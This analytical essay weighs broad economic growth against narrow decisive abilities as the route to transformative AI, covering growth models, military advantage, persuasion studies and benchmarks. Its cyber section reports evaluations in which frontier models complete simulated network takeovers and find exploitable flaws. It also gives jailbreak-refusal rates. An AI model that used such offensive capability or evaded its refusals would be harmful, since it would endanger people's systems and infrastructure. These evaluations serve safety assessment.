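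He compares this to health. A laboratory that wants to cure cancer has to get through every step of developing a treatment, including slow clinical trials. Even if it succeeds, people will still die of heart disease, strokes and dementia. To extend life greatly, researchers would have to overcome bottlenecks in one disease after another.

To see how the second bottleneck works, suppose AI speeds up research tenfold in industries that account for half of all spending, so that their productivity grows by 18 per cent a year instead of 1.8. Productivity in the other industries still grows by 1.8 per cent, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is one half.

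| Years after the speedup | Fast industries' share of spending | Growth of the whole economy's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 32% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 19% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 10% | 3.2% |

The fast industries keep improving at the same rate, but they contribute less and less to total growth. To keep growth high, AI would have to speed up research in the slow industries too. Discoveries may not help some of these much. A nursery school, for example, needs enough adults in the room, and better theories of child development won't do much to change that.

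### Two simulations of the future

To see how quickly automation might spread, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which part of each year's output pays for research. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth speeds up, but the tasks people still do slow the process down.

In one version, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year over people. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with no acceleration. For the first 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever.

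In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. By then the equations have stopped describing a possible economy, since a real one would run short of energy or materials first. If people instead keep some essential tasks permanently, growth eventually falls back to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

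The dates should not be taken too literally, because the faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the normal American rate. The simulation is more useful for showing that a growth explosion takes about 40 years even when every machine improves as fast as computers have.

Jones and Tonetti explain the difference between the two versions with a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, growth eventually explodes. The measure is roughly:

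(people's improvement + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ growth of output

If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and output grows by 3 per cent, the measure is about 1 at an automation rate of 1.7 per cent and about 2 at a rate of 4 per cent. The exact figure for the historical version is 0.95. Growth in that version would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time. Raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 2 per cent would take the measure above 1, so a small error in ChatGPT's dates could completely change the model's long-run outcome.

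The next few decades depend mainly on how fast AI takes over human tasks. At a constant 1.7 per cent a year, halving the number of tasks people do takes about 41 years, and at the computer industry's 4.2 per cent it takes about 17. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Charles Jones, objects that automation will come much earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The fastest scenario the post discusses has growth of 13 per cent by 2040, somewhat above the figure in the March draft, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent.

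We can't settle this disagreement by looking at history, because earlier machines each had to be designed for a particular job. An AI that can learn many jobs might spread much faster, as Claude has in Anthropic's own research. But that research is one kind of work, done on computers at a company with strong reasons to automate it, and nothing comparable has happened in nursing or plumbing.

### If machines can do everything

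Those who expect explosive growth reply that bottlenecks disappear once AI and robots can do every task. Aghion and colleagues accept this, as do Jones and Tonetti, since growth explodes in their models when nothing essential is left for people to do. The reply therefore holds, but it requires an AI that can do far more kinds of work than the imagined office worker and can control capable robots.

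Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Better robots might take over the wiring, but they won't necessarily replace athletes, because many fans want to watch people.

Even permanent bottlenecks would leave room for a very large change in how people live. Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that if people kept 5 per cent of all tasks and the rest cost nothing, output would level off at roughly eight times today's, assuming people could move freely into the remaining tasks.

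The economist Dominic Coey makes a similar point in *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025), arguing that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards while total growth stagnated. In the earlier calculation, for example, growth is down to 3.2 per cent after 30 years, but output is more than three times what it would have been without AI. Human bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against permanent tenfold growth than against a transformation in the broader sense. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's paper, Coey traces much of the wider dispute about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

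### Working around the bottleneck

Firms can sometimes get rid of a task that machines can't do. Grocers once had assistants who fetched each item from behind a counter. Supermarkets removed the need for them by putting the goods on open shelves and letting customers fetch their own. If AI makes some kinds of work almost free, firms will have a strong reason to redesign their products around that work and use less of everything else.

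Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this. In their model, people can invent new ways to do an old task, as when farmers went from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox to driving a tractor. But the list of tasks never changes, so nobody can make tilling the soil unnecessary. They left for later research a model in which new goods bring new tasks, though they expected many of its predictions to be the same.

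This reply is only partly right. A list of today's tasks probably overstates the number of permanent bottlenecks, so a threshold such as 95 per cent is only a rough guide. But firms have had decades to reorganise around cheap computing, and American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent. AI might help them reorganise faster, but the history of computers doesn't show that it would.

### Work that growth can do without

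Some human tasks may never hold back growth, even if people do them forever. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay the same size while everything else grows, without becoming endlessly more expensive. He suggests this might include hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

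In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so every task is essential and could limit output. This applies to pottery as well as electricity, though shortages of the two would have very different effects. If the world had only ten good potters, people might miss handmade bowls, but factories and power stations would keep running. A shortage of electricity would disrupt much more of the economy.

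Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He proves that the economy will then automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. After that, human labour adds to output instead of limiting it. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing power, people account for half of the total in an economy with 100 units of computing power, and about 1 per cent in one with 10,000. Output can then keep growing whether people work or not.

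Growth in Restrepo's model depends on how fast computing power expands. If AI does scientific work as well, output grows faster than computing power, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Jones and Tonetti get an infinite result because extra output in their model pays for more and better machines, while Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. (He has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, as the paper discloses.)

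Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and dispensable tasks gives good reason to doubt that a single permanently human job must hold back the whole economy. People could keep performing live theatre without limiting growth, as long as audiences didn't want to spend an ever larger share of their income on it. If they did, theatre would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Whether a task is dispensable therefore depends partly on what people will want when they are much richer. Restrepo treats his own examples as only illustrative.

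The distinction helps only if AI can do all of the bottleneck work, as Restrepo assumes. His results also concern the long run. He cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023 and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which would make those computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is very rough, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since, but it suggests that computing power could remain scarce for some years after AI becomes able to do everything.

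A narrow AI could still have a very large effect by causing harm. Charles Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its dangers, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

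## The case for superhuman ability in security and power

People who think a narrow AI could be transformative without raising growth usually expect one ability to give its owner power over everyone who lacks it. This is Karnofsky's third route, where AI is itself the driving technology. For example, a machine that could open any lock would add almost nothing to GDP, because people rarely pay to have a lock opened, but a gang that owned the only such machine could empty every safe in the city.

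### Why being ahead can matter more than being productive

In a contest, ability matters only in comparison with the opponent's. If two chess players improve by the same amount, each wins about as often as before, whereas if a town's two bakeries double their output, the town has twice as much bread. An advance by one side can therefore decide a contest even if it adds nothing to total output.

A simple formula shows how much a lead is worth:

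chance of winning = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

Here *x* and *y* are the abilities of the two sides, and *m* measures how much the contest depends on ability rather than luck. A raffle has an *m* of 1, so someone with 110 tickets beats someone with 100 only 52 per cent of the time. With an *m* of 10, a side with the same 10 per cent lead wins 72 per cent of the time, and with an *m* of 50 it wins 99 per cent of the time. A sprint has an *m* close to 50, since a runner who is 10 per cent faster hardly ever loses.

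A country that is superb at one military task might defeat a rival that is better at everything else, if that task decides the conflict. A laboratory, by contrast, gains little from being superb at one task when other tasks limit its progress.

### Nuclear weapons as the model

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a narrow technology that changed the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 per cent of US GDP. By the product rule, making all of that work free would have raised output by at most 0.4 per cent.

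The technology also had few other uses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as their model for "narrowly transformative" AI. They point out that economists don't generally count nuclear weapons or nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads into most industries, as electricity did. The bomb didn't lead directly to anything with wider effects either, but it permanently changed how great powers think about fighting one another, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build one.

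The United States built the atomic bomb first, but it did not come to rule other countries. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the two countries eventually reached mutual assured destruction, in which neither could attack without being destroyed in return. Reaching that point was dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

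Nuclear weapons also settled fewer conflicts than their power might suggest. The United States had thousands of them when it lost the Vietnam War.

### What makes a capability decisive

The history of the bomb suggests four conditions that determine whether superhuman ability at one task would shift the balance of power:

- **The size of the lead.** One aircraft with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as hundreds with ordinary bombs. A lead of a few per cent would have mattered much less.
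- **The time rivals need to copy it.** The American monopoly lasted four years. If it had lasted four weeks, the United States could hardly have gained anything from it.
- **Whether defenders can use it too.** An atomic bomb can't stop another atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States later spent heavily on systems to intercept missiles without achieving a reliable shield.
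- **Whether it works without other forces.** The bomb needed long-range aircraft and later missiles to deliver it. It could destroy a city but not govern one.

The last condition is the bottleneck problem again, with ships, soldiers and factories as the possible bottlenecks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most forceful case that AI could meet these conditions. Its authors are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a company that supplies data to AI developers. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly disabled a rival's infrastructure might achieve this. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation. It might gain this monopoly by finding all of a rival's nuclear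 submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an effective missile defence.

Locating submarines is a narrow task, and an AI that was superhuman at it would hardly affect GDP. But it might be decisive militarily, because a nuclear deterrent depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. If a country has ten submarines and a rival can locate nine, the tenth can still retaliate. Locating the last one as well would therefore matter far more than locating the first nine.

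But much of the paper is about a broadly capable system. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they value it mainly as a way to speed up every kind of military innovation. They compare a country that alone had it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Conquistadors had horses, steel, guns and many local allies, so the comparison doesn't show that one superior ability is enough.

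### Cyber operations

The strongest evidence for a decisive narrow ability comes from computer security, where AI has improved very quickly. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on puzzles that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

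The Institute also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first exploration to complete takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked the protective software that companies often install. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

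These omissions could matter a great deal because being stopped at any one step can end an attack. Suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. An attacker who makes no technical mistakes will finish only 19 per cent of the time. If the chance at each step is 1 per cent, the attacker will finish 72 per cent of the time. In a test without defenders, a stealthy attacker can get the same score as one who is easy to detect.

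Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system. A later version of the model passed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The Institute is building harder tests with active defences.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

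On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by human experts, it also broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system that are both difficult to attack.

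OpenAI made this judgement about its own model, using a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. The announcement describes successful attacks on individual pieces of software but no complete attack on an organisation with staff watching its network. Astra could meet the first condition for the Critical level without meeting the second.

These results make a large lead over human attackers plausible, at least in speed. A lead over other AI developers looks much shorter. Within six months of the April test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also taken over the whole simulated network in its best attempt. A government might get a lot done with a lead of a few months, especially if it kept its model secret, but it could not count on the lead lasting for years.

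Defenders can use the same cyber skills to prevent attacks, which makes these skills very different from the atomic bomb. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can repair it before anyone exploits it. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws Astra found to the affected software's maintainers.

Hendrycks and colleagues still expect attackers to have the advantage against power grids, waterworks and similar infrastructure. Operators often can't interrupt these systems to install a repair, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker may need only one. A utility with 200 serious flaws and a 99 per cent chance of repairing each has only a 13 per cent chance of repairing them all. Software that updates itself frequently, such as a web browser, is much easier to defend.

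A cyberattack may also achieve little without other forces. Cutting off a country's electricity for a week would be catastrophic for many of its people, but the country would still have its army and, in some cases, its nuclear weapons. Such an attack would be most dangerous if it opened an invasion or disabled the systems a government needs to retaliate.

### Persuasion

A politician who could win over every voter could gain power without an army. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI is better at changing minds than people who do it professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with either an AI or a person. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to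 100 before and after discussing it.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

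In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Conversations with AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the trained debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

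So the AI won by being fast, and there is little sign that it had found a superhuman way to argue. Speed is an advantage in text messages and online chats, but it might be a much smaller one in a courtroom or a face-to-face negotiation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

Most of the effect also faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

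Suppose a party's AI has a long conversation with a tenth of all voters, and 2 per cent of those voters switch to the party from its opponent. The party gains 0.2 percentage points and its opponent loses the same amount, so the margin moves by 0.4 points. That would change the result only if the election were very close. The real figure could be smaller, because people who change their minds about one policy may not change their vote, or larger if people talked to the AI every week.

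The experiments left out much of what happens in real political contests. Participants were paid, and outside an experiment most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing immigration policy with an unknown account. Participants also talked to strangers and didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They heard from only one persuader in each conversation, while in an election each side tries to answer the other.

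Persuasion therefore looks less decisive than cyber operations. Rivals hardly have to copy the ability, since the experiments used models from four competing companies. Two parties using the same model might also largely cancel out each other's efforts. The companies have more leverage than either party because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

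### Ding's argument from the industrial revolutions

History gives some reason to doubt that leading in one technology determines which country becomes the most powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he first studied past industrial revolutions to learn about competition over AI. He found the evidence didn't fit the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and most innovative industries.

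In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that countries gain economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy faster than others do. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a collection of reviews, discuss his main cases:

| Period | The more obvious technological lead | What Ding thinks mattered more |
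|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Textiles and steam engines | Britain had many engineers who could spread machinery and the factory system |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany's brilliant chemists | The United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries |
| Late twentieth century | Japan's success in consumer electronics | The United States spread computers more widely and more quickly |

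The Japanese case is especially useful because the usual theory's prediction failed. Japan dominated several of the leading industries of the 1980s, so under that theory it should have overtaken the United States, but it never did.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country full of firms that use moderately good AI will eventually outgrow one with a single brilliant laboratory. Ding therefore thinks the United States is better placed than China, because its computer scientists and AI specialists can spread more easily through the economy.

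Drezner and colleagues find the history persuasive but see problems in applying it to the future. General-purpose technologies are hard to identify until they have spread, and their benefits can take decades to appear. They also think Ding neglects politics, including governments that deliberately block a technology. Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, ask whether AI might break the pattern because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

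Ding writes about economic leadership, which is different from the ability to win a particular conflict. The Soviet Union never spread technology through its economy as successfully as the United States did, yet one narrow capability, nuclear weapons, made it too dangerous for the United States to attack for forty years. Those weapons did not keep its economy from stagnating or the country from breaking up.

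Broad economic strength also helps a country acquire narrow capabilities. The United States could afford the Manhattan Project and the aircraft to carry the bombs because it already had the world's largest industrial economy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They expect a country's strength to depend partly on how successfully it adopts AI, and they think access to AI chips could become a main source of economic power.

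The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy a new AI capability within months, the country that uses AI most widely has time to pull ahead, as Ding's theory predicts. If one country keeps a decisive lead for several years, it could use that lead to stop others from catching up, and the decades of gradual adoption that Ding describes might never happen.

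### Restricted release, patching and deterrence

Companies and governments can also try to keep a dangerous capability from becoming decisive, for example by limiting who can use it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections, but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. People working on defence are to get access afterwards.

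Restrictions have drawbacks and gaps. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. In tests where people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other OpenAI safeguards, such as programs that monitor conversations for abuse, are meant to catch some of the rest. But these safeguards don't stop a foreign government from training its own model, or constrain the company that already has one.

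Restricted release is more useful when defenders use the delay to repair their software. Three months might be long enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it would do little for a waterworks that can't replace its control system for ten years.

Deterrence could still work if repairs fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI powers are already in a standoff something like the nuclear one, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country seemed close to a strategic monopoly, its rivals would sabotage its AI project before it was finished, first through spying and covert interference and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Large data centres are hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and saboteurs could still get in through the network or the staff.

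The argument works best for superintelligence, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to need enormous data centres that rivals can easily see. A narrow system might need far fewer chips and be much easier to hide. Rivals would also have trouble deciding what to sabotage. Astra is a general-purpose commercial model, and OpenAI realised only during testing that it might have reached the Critical level. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services, but the same model can be both a threat and an ordinary service.

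Countries can also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, as they do with nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to deter this way because the victim may not know who was responsible. Terrorist groups are harder still to deter because they may have no territory to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from such groups, much as governments do with enriched uranium. But models are harder to contain than uranium, which is bulky and difficult to produce, because a thief who got hold of a finished model could copy it in hours.

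## Whether an AI can be superhuman at critical tasks and weak elsewhere

The case for the narrow profile assumes that an AI could do a few critical tasks far better than people while remaining poor at most others. This is possible for some tasks, since chess programs beat every human player and can do nothing else. But much important work is more like that of a detective, who interviews witnesses, reads accounts, searches rooms, writes reports and notices when somebody's story has changed. A machine that did all of that superbly could probably do most office jobs too. If the critical tasks are like detective work, no AI will fit the narrow profile, and there is no real choice between the two profiles.

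### The skills that research requires

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that research needs many more skills than it seems to. They looked at 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that 6 of the 14, including just one of the five most important, need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics, including coding. Those 6 include writing articles, applying for grants and standardising drug doses. The other tasks include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes.

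Erdil and Barnett call these labels guesses, and some are open to dispute. For example, they count teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning, but not planning and directing studies or developing new methods. Relabeling a few tasks can change the conclusion. Suppose the 14 tasks are equally large and make up all the work that people do in Benjamin Jones's main example. By his formula, an AI that did 6 of them could make research at most about 7 times as fast. If planning studies and developing methods also counted as reasoning, the AI could do 8, and the limit would rise to about 12 times, above the tenfold standard.

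Erdil and Barnett extended the exercise to 12 common research occupations. They asked GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, to sort each job's tasks into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things or completing complicated projects.

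They published their conversation with the model, so anyone can check the labels, but they don't report comparing them with the views of people who do these jobs. The labels for physical presence are probably the most reliable, because dissecting a mouse, for example, obviously requires someone in the room. The line between reasoning and computer use is much vaguer. Analysing the results of a trial could count as either, depending on whether the data arrive in one tidy file or in six programs.

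The labels also describe how people do the work now. An AI that can't hold a pipette could still choose the experiment and tell a technician how to run it. It would then be superhuman at a critical step and useless at the others, but the laboratory could work only as fast as its technicians.

Research also requires using software, working with colleagues and managing long projects, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to master ordinary jobs first. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could do all of a laboratory's work without being able to do ordinary jobs, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do just the few steps that hold a project up.

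### Mathematics and software

Mathematicians and programmers do nearly all their work by reading, thinking and writing. Computers can check much of this work, so AI can practise it without human help. In these fields, an AI might do the whole job with few other skills.

AI has come furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September on a corrected 43-problem version, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that many come with proofs a computer can check, and that the others could contain errors.

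Few theorems change what a hospital or a factory can do, so superhuman mathematics might not be transformative by itself. AI research would matter more, and lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Nearly all of it happens on computers, but someone has to keep a project on course for weeks. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering, but experts rejected the papers they produced.

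### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, measures how well AI agents complete long tasks. One of its 108 tasks is submitting an expenses claim. The agent has to read a guide to the rules, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank records, look up personal details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. To check the tasks' quality, the lab had two people complete each one independently.

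The test produces two scores. The strict score, also called binary, is the share of tasks an agent finishes with every detail right. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent that fills in a whole expenses claim but enters the wrong total gets most of the partial credit and no strict credit.

In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6 per cent. The same model scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld test, whose median task takes a person about two minutes. Task length seems to cause much of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take over 163 minutes.

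The agents were competent at clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort correcting mistakes. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and eventually filled the disk. The same faults would harm a long research project, which supports Erdil and Barnett's view that research requires more than reasoning.

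Strict scores have risen since June, but it is hard to tell by how much because the XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading in August, and AI companies often run the test themselves. In November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed two strict scores for Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting, 44.3 and 31.4 per cent. Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI test results, identifies the lower score as Snorkel's independent run. Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's figures for the August version as 39.6 per cent for Opus 5 and 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. In all of these results, the agents left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

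Newer models may do much better. Anthropic reported 89.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But that could be a partial score, and the tasks may have changed, so the result doesn't show that agents now finish most long tasks.

OpenAI published a partial score of 72.6 per cent for Astra, the model that did so well at mathematics, but this score covers only some of the tasks. Other agents with partial scores between 68 and 74 per cent have strict scores between 28 and 39 per cent, so Astra probably leaves most of the tasks unfinished too.

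Percentages from two different tests are hard to compare because one test may be harder, so comparing Astra with people is more informative. Very few mathematicians could solve most of the Tier 4 problems, while many office workers could submit the expenses claim. Astra therefore seems to be superhuman, or close to it, at some very hard tasks and worse than an ordinary employee at some much easier ones.

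Even so, the same model can write letters, translate contracts and explain a medical report, unlike the imagined AI that can only design chips. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are broadly capable and exceptionally good at a few things.

### Whether abilities rise together

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on an arithmetic test. Psychologists explain this with a common factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If AI abilities share a strong common factor, a company that makes its model better at research will usually make it better at bookkeeping too.

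The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on such a pattern. One number can summarise a model's results on many tests only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Results that R&D World (2026) collected from AI companies' own publications fit this quite well:

| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 77.8% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
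| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam, without tools) | 59.0% | 56.8% | 49.8% | 41.4% |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 88.0% | 87.9% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Short computer tasks (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

The models rank in almost the same order on every test. But three of the four are from one company, and all the tests are done on a computer. A common factor among these tests might not extend to work such as teaching a class or calming a frightened patient.

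One likely reason AI models' abilities tend to improve together is that training with more computing power seems to raise most of them at once. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities are highly correlated with the computing power used in training.

Everyday abilities have improved alongside exceptional ones. On OpenAI's own test of tasks such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten after a move, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

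Specialising doesn't always help much. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model designed for computer use. Its largest version has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model's strict score on OSWorld 2.0 was 21.2 per cent, about the same as that of Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model.

But abilities can improve together and still be very uneven. Children get better at both reading and running as they grow, yet a twelve-year-old may read as well as many adults and run much more slowly than they do. Each new AI could likewise improve at everything and remain far better at mathematics than at expenses claims.

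### Gaps that remain

*A Definition of AGI* offers the most detailed evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. It compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, using tests adapted from human psychology. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI that scored all 100 would count as AGI.

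| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, which is some evidence for a common factor, but the other three didn't change. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. An AI with this profile could do difficult work but would have to keep relearning how its workplace operates.

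Users can partly make up for this by giving the AI long notes to read each time. *A Definition of AGI* warns that this approach is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

The table probably understates how uneven these models are, because it shows their weaknesses but doesn't measure abilities beyond those of an educated adult. The mathematics questions, for example, go only as far as calculus, so a model that can do research-level mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that has just mastered school and early university work.

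Adding up the scores can also obscure a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight and doubts that an AI unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and recommends reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

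The definition also leaves some doubt about what an AI has to do by itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises it for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. This makes a large practical difference, because an AI that answers every question correctly but never starts a task itself needs someone to direct it all day.

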